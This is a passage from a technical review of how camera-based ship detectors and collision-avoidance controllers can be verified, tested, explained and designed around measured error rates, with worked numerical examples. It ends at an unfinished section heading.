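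*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) explains that calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, so developers multiply bounds for the separate layers. The product can be far too high. Twenty layers that each at most double a change give a bound of over a million, even if no real change grows nearly that much. Developers can avoid this by training the network with each layer's bound held at 1, which keeps the product at 1. The lead of one output over another can then change by at most √2 times the size of the change in the input.

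Checking a new image takes one pass through such a network and a division, which is fast enough to do on board. Calinescu and colleagues, for instance, use a run-time robustness check as an input to a controller. But the constraint makes the network less flexible and generally reduces its accuracy to some extent. It also means developers can't start with an ordinary pretrained network, which is what the NavEYE team did. Lébé and colleagues left out transformer-based detectors because constraining their attention layers is an open problem.

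In 2020, before their SHIPS experiments, Becktor and colleagues built a Lipschitz-constrained detector for ships and buoys. According to Lébé and colleagues, Becktor's team tested it on images with added noise and blur but did not calculate any guarantees.

Six years later, Lébé and colleagues knew of no Lipschitz-constrained detector except their own, LipSSD. They constrained the part that scores classes but not the part that places boxes. They trained LipSSD and an ordinary detector on deliberately altered images from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, then attacked both with kinds of alteration absent from that training. LipSSD's mean average precision was up to 15 points higher. This is evidence that LipSSD better resists the attacks they tried, but it doesn't provide a proof for any detection either.

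### From one label to many boxes

A detector outputs many boxes, so a developer first has to decide which of their properties must stay the same. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on a sonar detector, counts a failure if the score for an object's presence falls below a threshold or the object's class changes. A box could pass both tests and still move down by several pixels, which would make a ship appear much closer.

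*VerifIoU* (2024) addresses position by bounding the overlap between the predicted and true boxes around an airport runway. For a ship, an overlap of one half is too weak a guarantee, because a box that meets it can still double the estimated range. A proof that the box's bottom edge stays within one pixel of the true waterline would be more useful.

Overlap removal causes another difficulty. Detectors often produce several boxes for one object, so the software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any others that overlap it too much. Suppose two boxes around the same ship score 0.81 and 0.80, with bottom edges 10 and 12 pixels below the horizon. If the second score rises by 0.02, the software keeps the second box instead, and the estimated range jumps from 2,000 to 1,670 m. A small change in the network's output can cause a large change in the final result, so a proof about the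 network alone doesn't cover the whole detector. *VerifIoU* leaves overlap removal to future work.

The detector's size is another obstacle. *ROSAR* calls verifying full-size detectors infeasible in most cases. The 2025 competition included a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector, supplied by the team behind α,β-CROWN, that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. Shrinking a ship's camera image from 1,920 pixels wide to 52 would leave the 10-pixel boat in the earlier example about a quarter of a pixel long.

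On this small detector, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 cases and left 11 undecided. Each proof guarantees that at least one box still reports the object with enough confidence. The guarantee applies before overlapping boxes are removed and doesn't rule out additional false boxes. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 cases for a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change.

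Another tool, NNV, reported 71 proofs on the small detector, but one of its methods for larger networks uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a separate set of small photographs, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's 190 claimed proofs as wrong once they allowed for rounding errors of up to one millionth. A shipowner relying on a proof therefore also needs to know how the verifier obtained it and whether another tool gives the same result.

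### Pixel limits and changes at sea

Conditions at sea change images far more than most of these proofs allow. In one competition benchmark, each pixel of a 32 × 32 image can change by only one grey level. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 cases, with the easiest left out. In the earlier fog example, fog that reduces visibility to 4 km changes each pixel of a dark hull 2 km away by 129 grey levels.

The result is similar under the Euclidean norm. If the hull covers 1,000 pixels, each with three colour values, the fog moves the image by 0.506 × √3,000, or about 28, whereas Lébé and colleagues illustrate LipSSD with an attack of size 2. Glare can also turn a dark patch of sea nearly white, and replacing a familiar hull with a new design changes thousands of pixels.

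These proofs cover image tampering that is too slight for a person to notice but might still cause a failure. They also cover sensor noise that stays within the limit. But neither is the main problem for a camera in thickening fog.

A robust label can also be wrong. A network that labels every image "cargo ship" is perfectly robust but useless. A detector that mislabels a trawler as a cargo ship by a wide margin can have a large proved radius around that mistake. It may even be possible to prove that a detector that misses a boat will still miss it after small pixel changes.

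Conversely, an accurate network can lack robustness. The competition's three networks for recognising German traffic signs labelled between 82% and 96% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 43 of 45 cases and proved robustness in none.

### Verifying over a physical parameter

Uniform fog changes many pixels at once, but for a ship at a fixed range, the standard fog formula describes all those changes with one number, t, the share of the ship's light that reaches the camera. A developer can therefore check whether the detector keeps finding the ship as t falls from 1 to 0.14, without having to consider every pixel changing independently.

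Proofs for small pixel changes could cover this whole range. If the developer divides it into 86 steps of 0.01, a hull pixel changes by 1.5 grey levels across each step, or 0.75 either side of its value in the middle image. A proof that allows one grey level of change from the middle image therefore covers the step. If all 86 proofs gave the correct class, the result would hold for every fog density in the range.

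The proofs would probably become harder to obtain as contrast fell and the correct class's lead over the others shrank. The haze density at which the proofs first failed could help set the visibility limit in the operational design domain. The proofs would still apply only to the ship and background in that picture, under uniform haze. Covering patchy fog and camera noise would require more parameters or wider pixel limits.

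Several of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe vary physical quantities (though none varies fog). The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on three of these benchmarks.

| What varies | Images | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | Indoor objects, 32 × 56 pixels | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Slant of a digit | Handwritten digits | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle ahead, and four numbers controlling the scene | Generated camera images, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels | 9 | 12 | 0 |

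The camera movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. In the range example, one pixel of the ship's camera covers 0.03°, over 100 times that rotation. A rolling ship tilts its camera by whole degrees.

The distance test is closest to a ship's needs. It checks whether a network's estimated distance matches the distance used to generate the image, within a small margin. α,β-CROWN found a violation in 12 of 21 cases and proved that the other nine had none. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so the estimates could still be wrong if real vehicles look different. The digit test has the same limitation because it uses a learned model of slant.

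### Bounding the failure rate by testing

Testing can cover the whole detector, including the step that removes overlapping detections, and doesn't require a mathematical model of fog. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) argues for precisely defining the application domain and testing the system on it when full proofs are impossible.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence satisfies

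(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

For a ship, each trial should be a separate encounter, not a video frame. The developer might count a failure whenever a vessel comes within 2,000 m before the detector has found it. At ten encounters a day, 30,000 trials would take over eight years.

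The trials must also come from the conditions in which the ship will operate. If 5% of the trials are in fog, 30,000 trials include only 1,500 in fog. Even if none of those fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is 3/1,500, or one failure in 500 encounters. If every trial takes place in clear weather, there is no bound for fog.

Research on ship navigation algorithms has often relied on far fewer tests. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers and found that 86 used simulations with only 1 to 12 scenarios and 43 reported no validation. Even if 12 randomly chosen scenarios all succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 22%. The formula doesn't strictly apply to these scenarios, because researchers often designed them by hand.

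### The VerifAI audit

VerifAI is a proposal for approving maritime AI products by testing them. Fraunhofer CML, a German maritime research centre, developed it with the BSH, Germany's maritime and hydrographic agency. In *VerifAI*, Koch, Stach and colleagues (2024) reviewed the makers' literature for 18 products from 16 companies. They found that all 18 used colour cameras, and they found no IMO performance standard for such cameras. They concluded that the European Union's approval procedures for marine equipment could not assess these products and proposed an additional procedure, Module K.

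*VerifAI*, a journal article on the study by Stach, Koch and colleagues, describes an audit of whether a system works. The auditor doesn't need to know how it works internally. The maker divides the product into modules and states each one's inputs, expected outputs and operational design domain. It also proposes how to measure success and what result counts as a pass. The auditor checks the maker's documents, then measures the system's performance on data the maker did not use in development. A software update or a change in operating conditions can trigger another audit.

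The study's worked example is a fictitious camera that finds ships and displays their bearings. Its data sheet specifies that it recognises 95% of ships, with fewer than 5% false detections. This applies only to cargo ships in daylight and clear air, when the ship carrying the camera rolls by no more than 5° and pitches by no more than 3°. Because the camera is fictitious, the 95% is a target and not a test result. Koch and colleagues present no audit of a real product, so it remains unknown how many unsafe detectors the procedure would catch.

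If the camera detected all 59 ships in an independently chosen sample, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that its recall was at least 95%. But a camera with 99% recall would fail this test 45% of the time. Testing 181 ships and allowing up to four misses gives the same confidence, and a camera with 99% recall would pass 96% of the time. The auditor would need a separate sample of this size for each condition that needs its own guarantee.

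Koch and colleagues suggest that auditors could create some test images with image generators, and they show examples of ships in a storm. Such images could reveal weaknesses, but the failure rate on generated storms does not bound the rate in real ones.

The study covers only frozen models, whose weights stay the same after approval. Freezing the weights prevents later training from invalidating the test, but a gradual distribution shift can still invalidate it. The shift will trigger a new audit only if monitoring at sea detects it.

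### When the inputs shift

A proof about a stored image remains true after the weather changes, but it covers only images within a certain distance of the stored one, and a new image may lie far outside that range. A Lipschitz constant is more general because it depends only on the network, so it applies equally to a foggy image or an unfamiliar hull. The system can use it to calculate, for each detection, how much the image could change without changing the result.

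However, that distance is a poor warning of gradual shift. It is the network's lead divided by the fixed constant L. If the detector stays confident while its errors increase, as the network did in Vogt and colleagues' test with rotated digits, the calculated distance may stay large too.

A proof that covers a range of fog densities could still support using the detector as fog thickens, as long as the density stays within that range. The ship would need a reliable way to measure the density, probably a separate visibility sensor, because Taylor and colleagues' camera-based estimators recognised fog poorly. Salt on the lens would need a separate proof.

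A statistical bound can weaken quickly under distribution shift. As with conformal prediction, the developer has to increase the bound on the failure rate by the total variation distance between the test conditions and the new ones. A distance of 0.01 turns a bound of one failure in 10,000 encounters into one in 99. The actual rate may be much lower, but the developer would need new trials in the changed conditions to show that.

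## What do explanations of a detection show?

Trials can measure how often a detector finds ships, but they do not show which parts of the image it uses. A detector might find 95% of the ships in a test by responding mainly to their wakes, then miss a trawler that has stopped to haul its nets. Researchers use explanation methods to look for this kind of dependence.

Explaining why the detector reported a ship is different from explaining why the collision avoidance system chose a manoeuvre, because the detector takes pixels as input and the collision avoidance system takes tracks.

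### Gradient heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on one output of the network, such as the "ship" score of one box. The simplest kind measures influence by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel gets brighter. Software runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the layers from that score to find the gradient for every pixel.

In the two-pixel network used earlier to illustrate verification, the lead of "ship" over "buoy" near the original image was x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. The gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −3 for the second, so the second appears three times as strong on the map. But gradients describe only small changes. If the first pixel is darkened to black, the formula gives a lead of −0.1, which would change the label to "buoy". The network's actual lead is 0.3, because one of its middle neurons switches to zero as the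 pixel darkens.

Grad-CAM, a popular variant, stops at a middle layer, where the network holds a coarse grid of features. It weights each feature by its gradient and adds up the results, which gives a blurry map. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, tried both methods on the detector YOLOv3 with everyday photographs. Neither could isolate a single detection, and Grad-CAM highlighted all the objects of similar classes. With two ships in view, a map meant to explain the detection of one could highlight both.

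### Masking parts of the image

Masking methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) points out that they need no access to the network's internals. A shipowner could therefore use them on a detector bought as a sealed product.

Petsiuk and colleagues' method, D-RISE, starts with the box to be explained. It covers the image with a random mask that hides each cell of a 16 × 16 grid with a probability of one half, then runs the detector on what remains visible. It finds the new box most similar to the original and multiplies the overlap of the two boxes, the agreement of their class scores and, where the detector provides one, the score for containing any object. The product is the mask's weight, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.36. D-RISE repeats this for 5,000 random masks, multiplies each mask by its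 weight and adds the results. The brightest areas of the resulting map are those that tended to be visible when the detector still produced a similar box.

D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector never reported. When YOLOv3 missed a backpack, D-RISE still highlighted the straps, which suggests that the network had responded to the backpack but lost it at a later step. A developer could draw a box around a missed dinghy and check whether D-RISE highlights any part of it. A map that highlights nothing on the dinghy would suggest that the network had never learned the features needed to detect it.

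*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) reports that the results of this kind of masking are sensitive to the number of masks and how the software generates them, and *G-CAME* (2023) notes that one object can therefore have several explanations. Small boats are a particular problem. On an image 1,920 pixels wide, each cell of a 16 × 16 grid is 120 pixels across, while the 10 m boat in the earlier example is 10 pixels long at 2 km, so the map can hardly separate the hull from the wake. A finer grid would help, but it needs more masks.

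### Hull or water?

A developer who suspects that a detector relies on a particular feature can mask that feature and see how the score changes. Suppose the detector reports a ship with a score of 0.92. Masking the hull lowers the score only to 0.85, but masking the surrounding water instead lowers it to 0.30. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the software would still report a ship with the hull masked but would discard the detection with the water masked, which suggests that the network relies on the water.

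The result may have other explanations, because a grey patch cut to the outline of the hull still has the shape of a ship, and a hull surrounded by flat grey is unlike anything in the training data. The developer should repeat the test with a rectangular mask and with masks filled with patches of real sea. Masking one thing at a time can also hide a dependence. If either the hull or the wake is enough for a detection, removing one changes little, although removing both would change a lot. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) presents a method for finding patches that matter in combination.

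The most convincing check uses real vessels without wakes. In *Hull First, Wake Second*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 10,000 maritime images and labelled each vessel by whether it had a clear wake. They compared existing networks with their own, HullWake, which learns hull and wake separately and limits how much the wake can contribute to the score.

| Network | Average precision, all vessels | Average precision, weak or no wake | False alarms on wake-like water | Average score drop when the wake is weakened |
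|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.6% | 43.2% | 118 | 0.226 |
| YOLO11-m | 57.3% | 45.5% | 109 | 0.207 |
| Mask2Former | 58.9% | 48.6% | 90 | 0.178 |
| HullWake | 61.8% | 54.6% | 62 | 0.128 |

Faster R-CNN scored 11 points lower on vessels with little or no wake than on all vessels. Some of that gap may have other causes, such as slow vessels being smaller. The drop in score when the wake is weakened is more direct evidence that the existing networks rely on wakes. It is weaker evidence about HullWake, because training explicitly penalised such changes. The fall in false alarms, from 118 to 62, is better evidence that HullWake relies less on wakes. About two-thirds of the images were taken from the air, where wakes are easier to see than from a ship's mast. But on images from the Singapore Maritime Dataset, HullWake's gain over Faster R-CNN for vessels with little or no wake was just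 as large, at 10.2 points.

An older case shows how extreme the reliance can be. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an earlier type of image classifier. Average precision on boats was 77% for the neural network and 71% for the earlier classifier. Heat maps showed that the neural network used the boat's outline, while the earlier classifier mostly used the water at the bottom of the picture. The earlier classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

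### When a plausible heat map is wrong

A heat map that outlines a ship may not reflect what the network learned, because a simple edge detector would also outline the ship. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The second trains the network on shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn what a ship looks like. If the heat map stays much the same in either case, it does not explain what the original network learned. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the methods that failed.

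Later work narrowed this criticism. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that a heat map can pass both tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. Guided backpropagation modifies them by discarding negative contributions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that some failures came from the choice of test images. When they used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. They still agreed that nobody should debug a network with a map that does not depend on it.

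These studies used classifiers, but Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the random-weights test to three detectors, with four gradient methods each. They scored by eye how much the maps changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two methods but only 1 with both versions of guided backpropagation, whose maps kept a checkerboard pattern even when all the weights were random. The choice of detector therefore mattered more than the choice of method. The sample was only 15 images, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. In one passage, every method passes, but in the conclusion only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests.

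Wang and colleagues also published Grad-CAM maps, in which Faster R-CNN responds to the wake and HullWake responds mostly to the hull. These maps add little to the measured drops in score, because there are doubts about using gradient maps on detectors, and on Faster R-CNN in particular.

D-RISE passed the random-weights test because its maps became unintelligible. This shows that the maps depend on the network, but they could still point to the wrong cause. In a harder test, Petsiuk and colleagues created a false cue by adding a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant in the images used to train YOLOv3. When a dot on an empty background made the detector report a hydrant, the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

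Heat maps are commonly rated as correct if their brightest point lies on the object. By this measure, D-RISE was right 85% of the time and Grad-CAM 42%. But if a detector finds ships by their wakes, a faithful map should be brightest on the water and would be rated as wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Splitting "AI error" in a fault tree

Safety engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to its causes. The accident is at the top, and the branches below it lead to events that could cause it. Engineers keep breaking these events down until they are specific enough to prevent or assign a probability to. A neural network usually appears in the tree as a single event, "AI error", which nobody can break down further.

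Jungbauer, an engineer at TKMS Atlas Elektronik, proposes in a 2026 conference abstract to use explanations for this step. They would show, for example, whether the network classifies a ship by its hull or merely by the texture of the water, and an engineer would then enter each such weakness in the tree as a separate event. The abstract reports no results, so it offers no evidence that trees built this way are more accurate.

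As an invented example of what the split could add, suppose a detector that relies on wakes finds 2% of moving vessels too late, but 20% of stopped ones. If one vessel in ten is stopped, the detector is late in 3.8% of encounters. Off a port where half the vessels lie at anchor, it is late in 11%. A tree with separate events for moving and stopped vessels would predict this increase, but a tree with a single event at a probability of 3.8% would not.

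The developer would have to measure the 2% and the 20% on labelled images of moving and stopped vessels, because the heat map would not provide them. The tree could also omit weaknesses that nobody had noticed in the maps, so it would still need a branch for unexplained errors.

### Explaining a manoeuvre

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, trained a steering network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and learns from rewards and penalties. One network chooses the rudder angle. A second estimates the Q-value of that choice, which is the total future reward it should bring. Ordinarily this is a single number, but Yoshioka and Hashimoto built it as a sum:

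Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

A strongly negative value for one ship means the network rates it as dangerous. Comparing the values for the chosen rudder angle with those for steering straight indicates what a turn is for. In one simulated encounter, a turn to starboard at 600 seconds raised the values for collision avoidance, and a turn to port at 750 seconds raised the value for reaching the waypoint.

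The steering network also gives each ship an attention weight. These weights add up to 1, so attention alone can mislead: some ship must receive it even when none is dangerous. In the same encounter, a harmless overtaking ship received almost all of the attention once the others had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each ship's attention weight by its Q-value and call the product "intention". For example, a dangerous ship with a Q-value of −0.8 and an attention weight of 0.3 has an intention of −0.24, while a harmless ship with values of −0.1 and 0.7 has an intention of only −0.07.

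Their two measures of intention agreed at about 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. They leave the question of which is better to future work with experts. They conclude that seafarers can understand the explanations, but they did not test this with seafarers.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, did ask seafarers. The paper uses contrastive explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. The planner adds up several costs for each possible manoeuvre, such as collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and deviation from the planned course, and proposes the one with the lowest total. The explanation identifies the cost on which the proposal most improves on the alternative. Suppose a turn to starboard costs 2 for collision risk and 3 for deviation, while holding course costs 10 and 0. The largest reduction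 is in collision risk, so the screen shows how close the other vessel would come in each case.

Four experienced deck officers each watched four simulated encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter with two oncoming vessels, where the officers wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break a COLREGs rule. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, especially when several vessels were nearby, but also reported a higher workload. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide.

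Jose and colleagues call the method effective, but four participants are too few to establish that. No officer faced the same decisions without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations led to better choices. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the display partly because it was new.

### Would the supervisor notice a wrong picture?

Both studies gave the collision avoidance system exact positions for the other ships, so neither tested what happens when the detector is wrong. The way the explanations work suggests that they would not reveal such an error.

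If the detector misses a boat that no other sensor picks up, Yoshioka and Hashimoto's network calculates no Q-value for it, and the attention weights of the remaining ships still add up to 1. Jose and colleagues' display produces an explanation only when the planner first departs from the planned course or speed. If the missed boat was the only reason to turn, the supervisor would see no explanation.

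An explanation can accurately describe the system's calculation even when the calculation used a wrong position. In the earlier example, the system placed a target 300 m too far north. It could correctly report that it held its course because the calculated DCPA was above its limit.

The list of target vessels on Jose and colleagues' display would be more useful than the explanations for noticing a missed boat, because an officer on the bridge could compare the list with the view from the window. The test display had no live camera image, radar plotting aid or electronic chart, so the officers in the study had nothing to compare the list with.

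Explanations of a detection can sometimes expose a wrong label. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the example of a whaling ship that a classifier scored 28% as a training ship and 20% as a patrol boat. A heat map showed that the harpoon had raised the military score, which would let an operator resolve the doubt. This is one image chosen for illustration, and the close scores were already a sign that something was wrong. Someone on a ship's bridge would also need time to study the heat map.

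### Finding features that will change

Before a detector is deployed, a developer has time to look for features that work in the training images but will not work at sea. Checking thousands of heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar maps automatically. For the older classifier's pictures of horses, two of the four groups centred on a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the pictures. The method also revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the software had added around the picture, a fault that people had missed when inspecting its maps by eye.

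Ship datasets could contain similar cues. A camera on one supply vessel recorded most of WUTDet, so those images might share a piece of railing or a mark on the lens that images from another ship would lack. Sea colour and harbour backgrounds change with the route, and wakes disappear when vessels stop.

Once a map suggests such a cue, the developer can change the cue and see whether the output changes too. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". If a detector relies on wakes, the developer would next measure its recall on stopped vessels. If recall is low, the developer could add more stopped vessels to the training set or limit the influence of the wake, as HullWake does.

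During a voyage, the same methods are much less useful. On a powerful graphics processor, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN. In the earlier crossing example, the ships get about 500 m closer in 70 seconds. Gradient maps are faster, but as fog gradually thickens, they may keep highlighting the hull until the detection disappears. Explaining a missed boat also requires someone to know where it is. Jungbauer's abstract likewise describes using explanations to check the design and uncertainty estimates for monitoring at sea.

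## How can a controller be built around known detector errors?

A developer who has measured how often a detector misses vessels can choose the ship's responses to allow for those misses. For example, if the detector is often wrong when its confidence is low, the ship can slow down and look again instead of holding its course. Controller synthesis automates these choices. The developer supplies a model of the system, including the detector's error rates, and a formal statement of the requirements. Software then searches for a controller that meets those requirements.

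### A Markov chain with adjustable probabilities

A Markov chain describes a system as a set of states, with a probability for each step from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

Calinescu and colleagues use a Markov chain to model a small robot that drives between waypoints and may meet another moving robot. At each waypoint there is an 80% chance that the other robot is nearby. If it is, there is a 25% chance that the two are on a collision course. A neural network predicts "collision" or "clear", and the robot either drives on, which takes about 10 seconds, or waits 5 seconds and looks again. A collision delays it by about 2.6 seconds.

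The model leaves open what the robot does after each prediction. The controller's settings are probabilities, such as the chance of waiting after a "collision" warning, and each set of values gives a different controller. The main requirement is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic:

P≥0.9 [¬collision U done]

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The probability that the robot reaches its destination without colliding on the way must be at least 0.9. This threshold would be far too low for a ship, but Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions only damage and delay the robot.

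A simplified version of the model is small enough to solve by hand. At each look, let s be the chance that the robot drives on safely, a the chance that it drives into a collision, and w the chance that it waits. Waiting takes it back to where it started, so the probability P of arriving without a collision satisfies P = s + w·P. Since s, a and w add up to 1,

P = s / (s + a)

In tests, the network missed 9.5% of collision courses and gave a false warning in 22.4% of clear cases. If the robot waits after every warning, s is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.776 = 0.666 and a is 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.019, so P is 97.2%. The table compares this controller with three others.

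| Controller | No collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 80.0% | 10.5 s |
| Wait after 70% of warnings | 90.6% | 11.6 s |
| Wait after every warning | 97.2% | 12.3 s |
| Wait whenever the other robot is near | 100% | 30.0 s |

Only "always drive on" fails the requirement. The choice among the other three depends on how much delay the operator will accept for a lower risk. For models with many more states, a program called a probabilistic model checker does these calculations. Calinescu and colleagues use PRISM.

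### The three stages of DeepDECS

DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, checks how trustworthy each prediction is while the system is running. One check passes if the network's confidence, after temperature scaling, is at least 0.8. Another passes if the network is locally robust at that input.

In the first stage, the developer runs a labelled test set through the network, sorts the results by which checks they passed, and counts the errors in each group. The table shows the counts from 49,000 test cases for the robot with only the confidence check.

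| True situation | Prediction | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Collision | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| Collision course | Clear | 180 | 353 |
| Clear | Collision | 1,266 | 8,447 |
| Clear | Clear | 25,095 | 8,571 |

A "clear" that passed the check was wrong in 0.7% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a "clear" that failed it.

DeepDECS calculates error rates separately for each true situation. Collision courses make up 11% of the test set but 25% of the cases in the model. This difference does no harm if the network's error rate for each situation is the same in both. The developer can enter the mix of traffic separately, which avoids applying precision measured in a harbour to open water.

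The second stage adds the error rates to a model that originally assumed perfect perception, so the controller now receives only the prediction and the result of the check instead of the true situation. For instance, when there is a real collision course, the prediction is "clear" and passes the check 3.2% of the time, and is "clear" but fails the check 6.3% of the time.

The third stage searches for good settings. With one check, the robot's controller has four settings, one for each combination of prediction and check result. Trying 11 values for each, in steps of 0.1, gives 11⁴ = 14,641 candidates. The software discards those that break the requirement and, from the rest, keeps those that no other candidate beats on both safety and time.

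In the simplified model, a robot that drives past a nearby robot only after a checked "clear" prediction avoids a collision 98.8% of the time and takes 14.0 seconds on average. Without the check, a controller could reach the same average time by also waiting after 27% of "clear" predictions, chosen at random, but it would avoid a collision only 97.5% of the time. For the same average time, the check roughly halves the chance of a collision, from 2.5% to 1.2%.

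Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is usually wrong can help, since a failed result then suggests that the detector is right. But the proof assumes that the error rates are known exactly. Each extra check doubles the number of groups the test cases are split into, so each group has fewer cases and its measured error rates are less certain.

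They also prove that a controller using the network can never do better than the best controller with perfect perception. A developer can therefore start with the simpler model, which assumes perfect perception. If no controller meets the requirement in that model, improving the detector will not help.

### Two evaluations on land

Calinescu and colleagues tested DeepDECS in simulations of the robot and of a system that keeps drivers attentive. For both systems, they synthesised controllers with no checks, with each check alone and with both checks, and compared them with controllers that had perfect perception.

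For the robot, either check brought the trade-off between safety and time closer to that of perfect perception. Using both worked best, but the second check added less than the first. When controllers were synthesised on the assumption that the network was always right, their predicted results differed from the actual ones, and only two of the predicted results met the 0.9 requirement.

The driver system is for cars that drive themselves but may prompt the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using eye movements, heart rate and data from the car, all recorded in a driving simulator. The controller can give any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration, including none, for eight options in all. Two requirements limit the total risk and the total nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip.

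With both checks, this controller has 12 settings with eight possible values each, which gives about 69 billion combinations. That is too many to try one by one, so Calinescu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The confidence check helped much more than the robustness check, and using both was only slightly better than using the confidence check alone. None of the controllers that assumed a perfect network met both requirements.

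The computing time was modest. Synthesizing the controller took less than an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on five processors for the driver system. Checking one prediction took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, provides the models, networks and data needed to repeat the work.

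Neither system is a ship, and neither network detects objects in camera images. The robot's network receives five numbers describing the other robot's position and motion. The model assumes that the robot always detects the other robot when it is nearby, so the network only predicts whether they will collide. A ship's model would need a separate error rate for failing to detect a boat, which is an error at an earlier step.

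### An invented ship case

Suppose a collision avoidance system labels each approaching vessel or suspicious patch of sea "collision course" or "clear". The correct label is "collision course" in one case in ten. A run-time check passes 80% of inputs, whatever the correct label. The system misses 2% of collision courses when the input passes the check and 20% when it fails.

If the ship holds its course after every "clear", the chance of wrongly doing so at one decision is

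0.1 × (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.0056

If it holds its course only after a "clear" that passes the check, the risk is

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0016

This is the risk of staying on a collision course, not of colliding, because the ship may detect the other vessel later or the other vessel may turn away.

The cautious controller reduces the risk by 71%, but it causes delays. Nine in ten approaches are harmless, and a fifth of those fail the check. Even without false warnings, the ship would therefore slow down for a closer look at a harmless approach in 18% of all decisions.

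If the risk must be at most 0.003, the software can search for a controller that sometimes holds course after an unchecked "clear". Let x be the probability that it does so. The risk is then 0.0016 + 0.004x, so x can be as high as 0.35. This reduces unnecessary delays from 18% to about 12% of decisions. A ship's officer might reasonably object to a controller that decides this at random. A developer could instead divide the failed inputs into "nearly passed" and "clearly failed", measure each group's error rate, and have the controller always slow down for the group with the higher rate.

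Now suppose that conditions change gradually and the miss rate for checked inputs rises from 2% to 10%. The cautious controller's risk becomes

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.008

This is five times the calculated risk and higher than the original risk of holding course after every "clear". The calculation is still correct for the model, but its guarantee no longer applies to the ship.

The result would be less dangerous if the new conditions also made the check fail more often, because the ship would then slow down more often. The worst case is a shift that increases errors while the check keeps passing, which can happen when confidence stays high. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow. They leave monitoring for such changes to future work.

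A drift alarm could trigger a new calculation, but the evidence accumulates slowly. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% would take about 60 real collision courses that passed the check, by the sample-size formula used earlier for recall. In this example, that means about 740 approaches, or 74 days at ten a day.

### Repairing the network during use

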